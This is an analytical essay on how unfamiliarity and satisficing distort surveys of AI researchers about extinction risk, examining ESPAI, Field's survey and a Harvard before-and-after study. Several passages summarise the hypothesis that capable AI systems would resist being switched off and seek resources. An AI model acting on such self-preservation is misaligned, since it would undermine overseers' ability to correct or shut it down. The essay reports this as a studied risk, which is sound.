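# How respondent unfamiliarity distorts surveys of AI researchers about risk

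## The surveys, what they ask and why unfamiliarity matters

For more than fifteen years, researchers have polled AI experts on when machines will match human abilities and what will happen to humanity afterwards. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran one much-cited series of these polls, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its respondents are published AI researchers who know the technology well, but many of them have thought little about its long-run consequences, which several of the most quoted questions ask about.

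Respondents are unfamiliar with a question when they have not thought or learned much about its subject beforehand, even if they are experts in related areas. Someone who trains language models for a living can first encounter the question of human extinction while filling out a survey. Survey methodologists have found that unfamiliar respondents often answer anyway, and that their answers depend a good deal on the question's wording and format. The surveys' own data help show how much this affects the published estimates of AI risk.

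### How AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 round in full. The researchers began with about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. By the time the survey closed on October 24, 2023, 15% of the people with working addresses (2,778) had responded.

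The surveyors wrote to every author they could reach, so they did not have to judge who counts as an expert. Researchers qualified by having a paper at a machine learning venue, and a paper on image recognition counted as much as one on the risks of advanced AI.

The surveyors tried to recruit ordinary researchers as well as enthusiasts. In a pilot, they offered $50 to 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so they offered everyone $50 or an equivalent donation to charity. They estimated that the survey took a median of 16 minutes. They also sent at least four reminders. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong opinions about risk would have little reason to opt in or out.

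Paying respondents and keeping the invitation vague are sensible precautions, but they bring in people with no particular interest in the subject, who are presumably the least likely to have thought about it before. A survey that only enthusiasts answered would have a worse sample, although its respondents would have thought more about their answers beforehand.

To keep the survey short, the surveyors sent most questions to only 5% to 50% of respondents. Grace points out in *FAQ*, a 2025 reply to critics, that each of these groups is still an unbiased sample of all respondents because it was chosen at random. Some critics had taken the small numbers as a sign that people skipped the questions about extinction. But on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 95% of respondents reached the end. These figures are good evidence, as Grace argues, that unconcerned people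 did not drop out. They also mean that nearly everyone gave an answer, whether or not they already had a view.

### What the surveyors asked and what they found

The long-range timeline questions concern two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines, without human help, could do every task better than people and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both, respondents were to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone would adopt it, and ignore cases where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. For HLMI, they were also to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

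Half of the respondents then estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities framing). The other half estimated the chance that the milestone would be feasible within set periods, which for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years framing).

The extinction question had three versions with slightly different wording, and each respondent saw one. One version begins "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction" and also includes similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Everyone also got a broader question, which told them to suppose that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

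Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, pooling both framings. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. The same procedure put FAOL decades later, although the two milestones sound nearly alike. On the broader impact question, the median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 5% and the mean 9%, and 38% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. The three extinction questions produced medians of 5% or 10%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts how press coverage in January 2024 reduced these results to a single claim, that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

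### Earlier rounds and other surveys

The 2016 and 2022 rounds drew on two venues, NeurIPS and ICML, while the 2023 round drew on six. In 2022 the surveyors contacted a random half of the researchers who had published at the two venues, because they were sharing the address list with another survey team. Of those contacted, 738 (17%) responded, and 73% of the respondents finished. The questions barely changed between rounds, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the answers are reasonably comparable over time. Adding venues in 2023 does not seem to have affected the comparison much either, since the respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

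Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI hardly moved, from 2061 to 2060. It then moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047, in the about fourteen months before the 2023 round, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The median probability of extremely bad outcomes was 5% in all three rounds, even though the mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023. The stable median could reflect a settled opinion in the middle of the field, or a habit of writing "5" when one wants a number that is small but not dismissive.

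AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. Grace still described its results as "coming soon" in the 2025 reply to critics, and the 2023 round appears to be the latest with published findings.

Several other surveys offer a check on ESPAI, mostly because their authors asked in a different way:

- The NLP Community Metasurvey, which Michael and colleagues ran in 2022, asked researchers in computational linguistics whether they agreed with a series of statements. One of these was that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. Of a target population of 6,323, 327 people took part.
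- Field's 2025 survey of AI experts combined questions about catastrophic risk with a check on whether respondents had heard of basic concepts in AI safety, and so measured familiarity directly.
- A team at University College London put an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", to more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, as RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes. Respondents had to come up with the worry themselves. Grace puts the survey's response rate at 4%.
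- *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports on monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. Its members have a chance to get used to forecasting questions, which someone who fills in a single form does not.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on November 7 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favor slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This result is hard to interpret without the exact question, the answer choices and the list of people who received the survey. Slowing and stopping are different policies, and a respondent who has never weighed either may pick whichever option sounds moderate.

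### Two ways for a survey to go wrong

Nonresponse bias is the error that arises because those who answer a survey differ from those who do not. ESPAI has at least one well-documented case of a refusal linked to opinion: the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich received an invitation, read the questions and declined, according to Scientific American. One refusal changes nothing, but many refusals for similar reasons would. The size of the error depends on the response rate and on the gap between the two groups:

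*error in the average = (share who did not respond) × (respondents' average − nonrespondents' average)*

The respondents' average for extremely bad outcomes was 9%. Suppose, for illustration, that the people who never replied would have averaged 6%. With 85% of the sample missing, the published average would be about 2.6 percentage points too high. At a 15% response rate, the error is 85% of any gap between the two groups, so a low response rate doesn't bias the average if there is no gap.

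Measurement error is a separate problem, which arises when people who do respond give an answer that differs from their considered view, or have no considered view to give. Some of these errors are easy to detect. In 2023, 206 of 2,752 respondents gave probabilities that fell over time on at least one timeline question, which is impossible because a machine can't be more likely to exist within ten years than within twenty. Grace and colleagues discarded those answers, but they had no such way to detect a respondent who made up three numbers in rising order.

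Most of Grace's reply to critics deals with nonresponse, which is reasonable because most of the criticisms do too. But a better sample would not fix measurement error. Even if all 18,459 researchers had responded, the average could have been very precise and still have been based on improvised numbers.

### Why a larger sample does not always help

How much damage measurement error does depends on whether people err independently or together. Each answer can be thought of as a sum:

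*answer = considered view + shared bias + individual error*

Individual errors come from things like a misread line, a hasty guess or a bad mood. Some raise the answer and others lower it, so they tend to cancel, and the error left in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of respondents. If individual answers scatter by about 20 percentage points, that error is roughly 0.8 points for the 559 people who answered the impact question in 2022, and 0.4 points for the 2,704 who answered it in 2023. Grace and colleagues use this reasoning, known as the "wisdom of crowds", when they note that averages over many noisy predictions can still be fairly accurate.

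A larger sample does not reduce a bias that all respondents share. If a question's wording raises everyone's answer by three points, the average will be three points too high whether there are 500 respondents or 50,000. Confidence intervals don't show this bias because they reflect only the scatter in the answers. The interval around the HLMI forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, which Grace and colleagues attribute to the larger sample rather than to greater agreement among respondents.

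When respondents think a probability is very small, careless errors will raise the average answer, even if those errors have nothing to do with the question's wording. Answers can't go below zero, so someone whose considered estimate is 0.1% can err upward by many percentage points but downward by only a tenth of one.

Unfamiliarity matters because it probably turns individual error into shared bias. Respondents with a settled opinion can recall it and report it under almost any wording, but those without one have to form an answer on the spot. They draw heavily on the question itself, including its examples, its scale, the order of its options and any mention of extinction. Everyone who receives the same version sees the same cues, so their errors tend to go in the same direction.

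Surveyors can detect some of this with a split-ballot experiment, which gives random groups different versions of one question. ESPAI includes several such comparisons. If the groups' averages differ by more than chance would produce, the wording affected the answers. The size of the difference shows how much the wording mattered, but not which version, if either, comes closer to what people would say after thinking it over.

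### Expertise in AI and thought about its consequences

Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research who may lack general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that shape how AI develops. They cite evidence that subject-matter experts often forecast poorly. They argue that AI researchers are still worth asking because people who know the technology and have watched it progress are among those best placed to make an educated guess.

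AI researchers are better placed to answer some survey questions than others. ESPAI asks about the chance of human extinction, but also about 39 specific tasks, such as fine-tuning a language model without human help or folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee. A researcher who has fine-tuned models all year has direct evidence about the fine-tuning task. The chance of extinction depends on how systems that do not yet exist will behave, what companies and governments do with them, and whether anyone could correct a mistake in time. Researchers can publish at NeurIPS for their whole careers without giving these questions much thought. Unfamiliarity should therefore distort answers least on near-term technical tasks and most on the questions that get news coverage, such as extinction.

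How the numbers are used also matters. Grace says they are rough estimates and unlikely to be highly reliable as forecasts, but defends them on two grounds. The first is that policymakers have to bet on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding. The second is that the answers refute the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. For this second purpose, the 5% only has to reflect what researchers believe, which is a much easier standard to meet than being correct about the world. Unfamiliarity can still be a problem, because some respondents may have had no belief on the subject until they were asked for a number.

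## How familiar AI researchers are with the risk questions, and whether it changes their answers

A researcher can be unfamiliar with a question about AI and human extinction in at least four ways. Some people have never considered a scenario in which machines outperform humans at everything and humanity dies out or loses control. Others know the scenario from films or the news, but not the arguments for and against expecting it. A researcher may know those arguments well but have no practice in forecasting, which includes looking up how often comparable events have happened and checking old predictions against outcomes. Finally, someone may have a rough sense of how likely something is but little experience stating it as a percentage, especially when the chance is small.

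A respondent can have one of these gaps without the other. An AI safety researcher may know the arguments about extinction well but never have kept a record of forecasts, while a professional forecaster may have a long record but not know the arguments. Machine learning researchers routinely calculate with probabilities, but they can estimate most of these from data, and nobody has such data for human extinction.

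Surveys have measured how much AI researchers have thought about the scenario, and one small survey also tested whether they know some of the concepts in the arguments. Surveys have hardly measured researchers' skill at forecasting or at stating small probabilities.

### What ESPAI's respondents reported

In 2023, the ESPAI team asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace lists the five possible answers and the example given with each. "Very little" meant not being able to remember thinking about it, "a little" meant having come across it in a few conversations, and "a moderate amount" meant reading about it now and again. "A lot" meant having "thought enough to have my own views", and "a great deal" meant the topic was a particular interest.

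Only 10.3% of respondents chose "a great deal", and 7.6% chose it on a similar question about when HLMI will arrive. Grace treats the 10.3% as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who belong to the AI safety community, since anyone who works on the subject would presumably pick the top answer.

The boundary below "a lot" is more useful for judging unfamiliarity, because "a lot" is the first answer that mentions having views of one's own. Grace and colleagues count 1,113 respondents who chose "a lot" or "a great deal" (about 41% of the 2,704 who answered the question about long-run impacts) and 621 who chose "a little" or "very little" (about 23%). The remaining third or so chose the middle answer or skipped the question. So more than half of respondents did not say that they had thought enough to have their own views. Many of them probably had some opinion anyway, since people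 who occasionally read about a subject usually form one. But the group is large enough that its answers, if improvised, could affect the published medians.

"Social impacts" is also a broad phrase. Someone who has thought for years about unemployment caused by superhuman machines could truthfully answer "a great deal" but have barely thought about extinction.

The surveyors showed about half of the respondents an argument about risk from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but did not ask whether respondents already knew the arguments about risk. Russell argues that a machine's objective may not match human values, and that a sufficiently capable machine will try to keep itself running and acquire resources because both help it finish its task. AI Impacts reports that 54% of the 1,322 people who rated the argument said it points to a very important problem or one of the most important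 in the field, while 14% thought the problem unimportant or not real. Nearly equal shares thought that working on the problem today is more valuable (31%) or less valuable (30%) than working on other problems in AI.

Those ratings would be easier to interpret if respondents had also said whether they had seen the argument before. Without that information, readers cannot tell which respondents were reporting a judgment they had reached years earlier and which were reacting to a paragraph they had just read.

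ESPAI's only evidence on respondents' ability to state probabilities comes from their mistakes. Besides the people whose probabilities fell over time, some respondents gave three probabilities that added up to exactly 100%, such as 10%, 30% and 60% for three successive dates. They had apparently divided 100% among the dates, but the question asked for the chance that the milestone would be feasible *by* each date, and those chances need not add up to 100%. The surveyors removed such answers if the same person had also given falling probabilities elsewhere. Grace and colleagues put the number of people affected at 67 in one passage of their appendix and 7 in another, but even the higher figure is under 3% of respondents. Gross misunderstandings of the format were therefore rare, but a respondent who avoided them may still never have made a forecast and checked how it turned out.

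### Field's survey of safety concepts

Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) came closer to measuring knowledge of the arguments. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The 111 participants rated how well they knew eight concepts, four from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

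One of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones. A system built to cure a disease and one built to maximize profits would both have reason to avoid being switched off and to gain resources, because staying on and having more resources help with almost any goal. The concept is central to many arguments for extinction risk because it explains how a machine could become dangerous without anyone giving it a harmful aim.

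Field states in the abstract that only 21% of participants had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. For scalable oversight, meaning methods of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, 58% had at most heard of it. For the alignment problem, the general challenge of getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests, 33% had at most heard of it.

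Field also asked about machine learning concepts, which gives a baseline for these numbers. Everyone knew at least a little about machine learning algorithms, but 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, a basic idea in the theory of how models learn from data, and 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a type of statistical model. Researchers specialize, and many do not know the terms used in neighboring specialties. The difference between safety concepts and machine learning concepts is clearer among academics alone, 70% of whom were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence and 26% with empirical risk minimization.

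People may also know an idea without knowing its name. ESPAI's version of Russell's argument describes instrumental convergence in plain language without using the term. About half of Field's participants agreed that advanced AI will develop self-preservation drives, although agreeing with a ready-made statement is weak evidence that they already held that view.

About 10% of the 1,090 people who received Field's survey responded, and 87 of the 111 participants reached the final third. Most invitations went to NeurIPS authors, but Field also wrote to about 100 PhD students, roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts and the fellows of the AI safety program in Cambridge, England, that funded the study. Those fellows account for most of the safety researchers, who made up 9% of participants. They know the safety concepts far better than other researchers, so including them makes the sample look more familiar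 with the arguments than AI researchers in general probably are.

The presence of safety researchers also complicates Field's finding that the least concerned participants were the least familiar with safety concepts. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less inclined to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was a modest −0.23, which means familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The few safety researchers could produce most of that correlation. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If they also scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity, and familiarity scores in the whole sample had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, the gap between them and the rest would by itself create a correlation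 close to −0.2, even if knowing the concept made no difference to anyone else's answers.

Other comparisons in the survey are based on very few people. Of the about 26 respondents who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% (about four people) agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others.

Field concludes that skepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. But when Grace and colleagues asked 671 AI researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks result from misunderstanding AI research, 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Field's results give both explanations a little support, the second because the most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning concepts.

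Publicity familiarizes people with the scenario much faster than with the arguments about it. Two widely publicized letters about AI safety came out in 2023, months before that year's ESPAI, yet 621 respondents still said they had thought little or not at all about the subject. After the public warnings of September 2026, fewer researchers will be hearing of the scenario for the first time. But people can learn from a headline that prominent scientists are worried about extinction without learning why, or how other scientists respond.

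### Why people overstate what they know

ESPAI and Field both relied on respondents' descriptions of their own knowledge, which can be unreliable. In *The Over-Claiming Technique* (2003), Paulhus and colleagues asked people how familiar they were with a long list of names, events and concepts, some of which did not exist. People who claimed to recognize the invented items were over-claiming. This let the researchers separate real knowledge, measured by how well people told real items from invented ones, from a general tendency to claim familiarity.

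Experts can also claim familiarity with things they don't know. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about personal finance were more likely to claim knowledge of made-up financial terms, such as "pre-rated stocks". The researchers also gave some people an easy geography quiz, which raised their opinion of their own expertise, and those people then claimed to know more places that do not exist. Feeling like an expert seems to make unknown terms in the same area sound familiar.

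AI researchers are in much the same position when asked about AI. "Scalable oversight" and "instrumental convergence" sound like terms that someone in the field ought to know, and a specialist could guess at a meaning from the ordinary words in them. Field included no invented terms, so nobody can tell how many of the 21% were guessing. If, say, 6% of participants had claimed to know a fictitious concept fairly well, a good part of the 21% would be in doubt. Over-claiming would mean that the survey understates unfamiliarity, while participants who know the idea under another name would cause it to overstate unfamiliarity.

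The ESPAI scale is probably less vulnerable because its answers come with concrete examples. Respondents can more easily exaggerate having thought "a lot" about a subject than misremember whether it has come up only in a few conversations. Still, the answer "thought enough to have my own views" is flattering, and people who have just given a series of opinions on the future of AI may be reluctant to say they have no views of their own.

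### Whether familiar respondents gave different answers

On the three extinction questions, ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot or a great deal gave a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little or very little.

The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Respondents tend to choose round numbers, so a median of 9% most likely means that slightly under half of the high-thought group answered 10% or more. If a somewhat smaller share of the low-thought group did so, its median would fall to 5%. A few people choosing 10% instead of 5% can therefore move the median by several points. Other differences between respondents matter about as much. For example, those who took their first degree in Asia had a median of 10%, compared with 5% for Europe and North America.

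Respondents who had thought more about AI's impacts were more concerned about extremely bad outcomes, but those with long experience in AI were, if anything, less concerned. On the broader impact question, 58% of all respondents gave such outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 48% of those with 20 or more years in their current field.

Grace and colleagues also compared the high-thought and low-thought groups on the impact question, but two of their tables contradict each other. One shows that 71% of the high-thought group gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. The other gives that group's median for the same outcomes as 5%, but the median must be above 10% if 71% of the group answered above 10%.

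The overall results suggest that the 71% is wrong. About 1,030 people, or 38% of all respondents, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. According to the table, about 210 of them were in the low-thought group and 790 in the high-thought group. That leaves only about 30 of the 970 respondents in the middle of the scale, or 3%, which is hard to believe when the table gives 34% for the low-thought group and 71% for the high-thought group.

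The likeliest explanation is that the two percentages for the high-thought group ended up in each other's places:

| Impact question, 2023 | Little thought (621 people) | Much thought (1,113 people), as published | Much thought, with the percentages swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good outcomes above 10% | 68% | 41% | 71% |
| Extremely bad outcomes above 10% | 34% | 71% | 41% |
| Median for extremely good outcomes | 10% | 15% | 15% |
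| Median for extremely bad outcomes | 5% | 5% | 5% |

With the swap, the share among the remaining respondents is about 37%, which falls between 34% and 41%. The median for extremely good outcomes also fits, since a group can have a median of 15% only if at least half of its members answered above 10%. A smaller mismatch remains in the low-thought group, whose median for extremely good outcomes is 10% even though 68% of its members are listed as answering above 10%. Both figures could be right if the table counts answers of 10% *or more*, as Grace and colleagues do elsewhere in the paper.

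The same conflicting figures appear in the preprint that Grace and colleagues released in January 2024 and in the journal version of October 2025. The anonymized responses are public, so recomputing the table from them would resolve the conflict.

This matters because the surveyors cite the higher numbers from people who had thought more as evidence that respondents would not give far lower ones if they had more experience with small risks. As published, the table shows a gap of 37 percentage points between the two groups on extremely bad outcomes. With the percentages swapped, the gap is 7 points, about three times what chance alone would typically produce, so it is probably real but small. In replying to critics, Grace writes that high-thought respondents give "similar and somewhat higher numbers", which fits a gap of 7 points better than one of 37.

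Over-claiming could hide part of the difference by placing some unfamiliar people in the high-thought group, but it would have to be common to matter much. Even if a quarter of that group had thought little about the subject, a true gap of about 9 points would have shown up as 7.

Grace uses the low-thought group's median of 5% to show that people with a strong interest in AI risk did not produce the headline result. The argument works, because the median is still 5% when everyone else is removed. But 5% may be a default answer, so the result does not show that the remaining respondents had a view to report.

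### Learning or self-selection

If people who have thought more about AI risk are somewhat more worried, thinking about it may have made them worry, or they may have thought about it more because they were already worried. A one-time survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Grace and colleagues mention both as a reason the result is hard to interpret.

Self-selection is easiest to see among specialists. In February 2026, 59 people about to attend a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25%, five times ESPAI's usual figure. The question did not mention AI, so their estimates may include other causes, such as nuclear war. More importantly, people who consider extinction very unlikely seldom choose a career in preventing it, and the organizers would have had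 little reason to invite them. We therefore can't infer from the 25% what an average machine learning researcher would believe after studying the arguments for a few years.

Specialists also disagree with one another, and unfamiliarity with the topic can't explain their disagreement. Estimates at the summit ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found a similar spread of opinion among 25 researchers recruited largely for their knowledge of the subject. The interviewers defined each technical term when it first came up, which removed one source of confusion. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about basic matters such as timing, and academics were more skeptical of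 explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

To find out how learning changes people's answers, researchers have to question the same people before and after they receive information. Field did this by having participants rate the same statements before and after reading one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings about technology: an excerpt from Russell, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy and a passage from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes rapid progress toward superhuman AI. The fourth, a magazine article that did not mention extinction or human-level AI, served as a baseline.

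Concern rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. Field takes this as a sign that people hold coherent worldviews that resist change, but the experiment was too small to support that conclusion with much confidence. The 87 participants were split among four texts, so each group had about 22 people, enough to detect a large effect but not a moderate one. The reading also took less than five minutes, so it gave participants very little information.

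Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied a stronger treatment. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has written a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. On March 11, 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned Soares for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event. They answered a version of ESPAI's extinction question, with ranges to choose from and an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

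The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most of the movement came from people who knew less about the topic:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

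Before the event, familiarity with the subject had no significant relationship with people's estimates. The hour of argument raised the estimates of the less familiar above those of people who already knew the subject. In ESPAI, by contrast, people who had thought more about the subject were slightly more worried.

The audience did not resemble a sample of AI researchers. Half worked outside academia and 15% were retired. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book on extinction, and their estimates beforehand were already about three times the ESPAI average on the question that Kestin and Soares adapted. There was no comparison group that heard a different talk, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Attendees also rated their prior familiarity only after the event. Those whom the talk had just persuaded might well have decided in retrospect that they had known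 very little before, which would exaggerate the difference between newcomers and experts. Only two of the ten experts changed their answers.

Even so, the result is relevant to ESPAI's low-thought respondents. Nine of the 15 Harvard attendees with little prior familiarity changed their estimate within about an hour, all in the direction the main speaker was arguing. People with a settled view would not move so easily. The newcomers also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, which suggests that a respondent's confidence does not reliably indicate how long they have held an opinion or how thoroughly they have tested it. Nobody has run the same study with a speaker who thinks the risk is negligible, and such a speaker might have moved the newcomers just as far in the other direction.

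This suggests a third explanation for the pattern in ESPAI. Most writing about extinction from AI is by people who take it seriously, because those who consider it far-fetched seldom write books about it. Researchers who read about the topic therefore see more arguments for taking the risk seriously than for dismissing it. They learn from this reading, but because the selection is unbalanced, their higher estimates could be more or less accurate than their original ones.

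People can hear both sides at length and still disagree. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by Karger and colleagues, forecasters and specialists spent months estimating threats to humanity, exchanging reasons and trying to persuade one another, with rewards for doing it well. Some were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. The participants' views on AI barely converged. Grace and colleagues report that, at the end, the superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI experts' was 3%.

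By then both groups had considered the question far longer than almost anyone who fills out a 16-minute survey. The superforecasters' risk estimates were less than one-tenth as high as those of ESPAI's low-thought respondents, while the estimates of specialists at the 2026 summit were five times as high. Part of this gap comes from the questions, since the tournament figures are for extinction alone and the other two include disempowerment. But familiarity does not move everyone's estimates in the same direction. It seems to have more effect on how firmly people hold them, since newcomers at Harvard changed theirs in an hour while tournament participants mostly kept theirs for months.

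The high-thought and low-thought groups in ESPAI had similar medians, so a survey restricted to people who had thought about the subject would probably not have produced a very different headline figure. But an unfamiliar respondent's 5% might still change after a conversation with a well-informed colleague, or even if the question were worded differently.

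## Satisficing and answers made up on the spot

Someone who has never considered whether AI could cause human extinction can still write down a probability in less than a minute. Survey methodologists have several theories about how people come up with such answers, and the theories differ on how informative an average of thousands of them is.

### The steps in answering a question

Krosnick (1999) writes in *Survey Research* that a careful respondent works out what the question means, searches their memory for relevant information, combines it into a judgment, and translates that judgment into one of the possible answers.

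ESPAI includes a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A specialist in image recognition who reaches it has to decide what disempowerment means, such as whether it would include people voluntarily leaving most decisions to machines and living comfortably. Two of the three versions of the question also set no deadline, so the probability could cover the next century or the next ten thousand years.

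Searching memory is harder. A researcher who has followed the debate can recall arguments on both sides, and perhaps an estimate they made earlier. The image recognition specialist may recall a film, an open letter and a model's recent failure at an easy task. None of these is much evidence about extinction, and there is no obvious way to weigh them against one another, so the specialist is likely to get stuck at the judgment step. Even someone who decides extinction is "unlikely" has to choose a number, and 1%, 5% and 10% would all fit.

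Other researchers may get stuck at the same step because they think nobody can put a meaningful probability on an event with no precedent and no data. That is a considered view, but ESPAI asks for a number, and a researcher who types "5" has not reported that view.

### Opinions about laws that do not exist

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse wrote about *nonattitudes*, answers from people who had no view on a subject before the interviewer brought it up. He had studied a survey in which the same Americans answered the same political questions several times between 1956 and 1960. On some issues, a substantial minority gave answers in one interview that did not predict their answers in the next. Converse concluded that these people had in effect answered at random, because they wanted to cooperate and did not want to look ignorant.

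People can also change an answer because they have changed their minds, so other researchers looked for a question nobody could have a view on. In a 1980 study, George Bishop and colleagues asked people whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. *Vanity Fair* (2019), a short University of Cincinnati item about Bishop's work, recalls that one third gave a firm opinion. The share fell to about one in ten when interviewers first gave people an explicit chance to say they had no opinion.

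Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, ran a similar test in Britain. In August 2006, interviewers from the polling company Ipsos MORI visited people in 210 parliamentary constituencies, aiming for ten in each. They asked some about a Monetary Control Bill and others about an Agricultural Trade Bill, both fictitious. Respondents could support or oppose the bill, strongly or mildly, or choose "neither support nor oppose". The interviewers did not offer "don't know" but recorded it when someone volunteered it.

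Only 15% took a side on the Monetary Control Bill and 11% on the Agricultural Trade Bill, far fewer than in Bishop's study. But between a fifth and a quarter of respondents chose the middle answer, so in total roughly 35% gave some answer to the question as worded. That is about as many as in the American study, which offered no middle answer.

The people who took sides favored the Monetary Control Bill by two to one, and Labour Party supporters were more likely than others to back the Agricultural Trade Bill, so the answers were not random. Sturgis and Smith suspect that Labour supporters thought the second bill was about aid and debt relief for poor countries, which were in the news at the time. Respondents seem to have guessed what each bill would do and based their answers on that guess.

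Sturgis and Smith also found that people who knew more about politics were less likely to take a side, but people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to. For the Agricultural Trade Bill, each step up the scale of interest multiplied the odds of taking a side by about 2.5. The effect was larger when interviewers had asked about political interest just beforehand, presumably because people who have just claimed to follow politics feel they ought to have an opinion.

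AI researchers are under at least as much pressure to have an opinion about AI, because they have built careers on the subject and were invited to the survey for that reason. Their expertise may therefore make them more willing to answer a question about extinction without giving them much basis for an answer.

Unlike the fictitious Public Affairs Act, extinction from AI is a real issue, and machine learning researchers know far more about it than anyone could know about the Act. The experiments show that a high response rate is poor evidence that respondents hold views, but we cannot use them to estimate what share of ESPAI's respondents made up an answer.

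### Krosnick's theory of satisficing

In 1991, Krosnick proposed that many odd patterns in survey answers arise because respondents often try to save the effort of thinking. He called this *satisficing*, a term he borrowed from the economist Herbert Simon. A satisficing respondent looks for an answer good enough to move on, while an optimizing respondent carries out all four steps thoroughly.

Satisficing comes in degrees. In the weak form, respondents go through every step of answering, but carelessly. In the strong form, they skip recall and judgment and look for an answer that seems reasonable and easy to defend, often by taking a cue from the question's wording. If they find no cue, they may pick an answer arbitrarily.

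| Form | What respondents do | Typical signs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak satisficing | Carry out all four steps, but less thoroughly | Choosing the first acceptable option in a list; agreeing with a statement without looking for reasons to disagree |
| Strong satisficing | Skip recall and judgment | Choosing the middle of a scale or the status quo; saying "don't know" to save effort; choosing at random |

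Because "don't know" can be a shortcut as well as an honest answer, offering it may invite some people to satisfice.

Krosnick expects more satisficing when the task is difficult, and less when respondents have high ability and motivation. The task is more difficult when the question is hard to interpret or the relevant information is hard to recall and combine. Ability includes general mental skill, but also practice in thinking about the topic and having already formed a judgment about it. Motivation depends partly on whether respondents care about the topic, whether they think the survey will do any good, and how tired they are.

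Much of the evidence comes from experiments that vary the order of the answer choices. A satisficer reading a list can stop at the first acceptable option, while someone hearing a list remembers the last options most easily. In his 1999 review, Krosnick found that when order mattered, people always favored the early options in written lists of distinct options and nearly always favored the late ones in lists an interviewer read aloud. These effects were generally larger among people with weaker cognitive skills. One strong order effect vanished when respondents had first answered other questions on the same topic, which presumably brought what they knew to mind.

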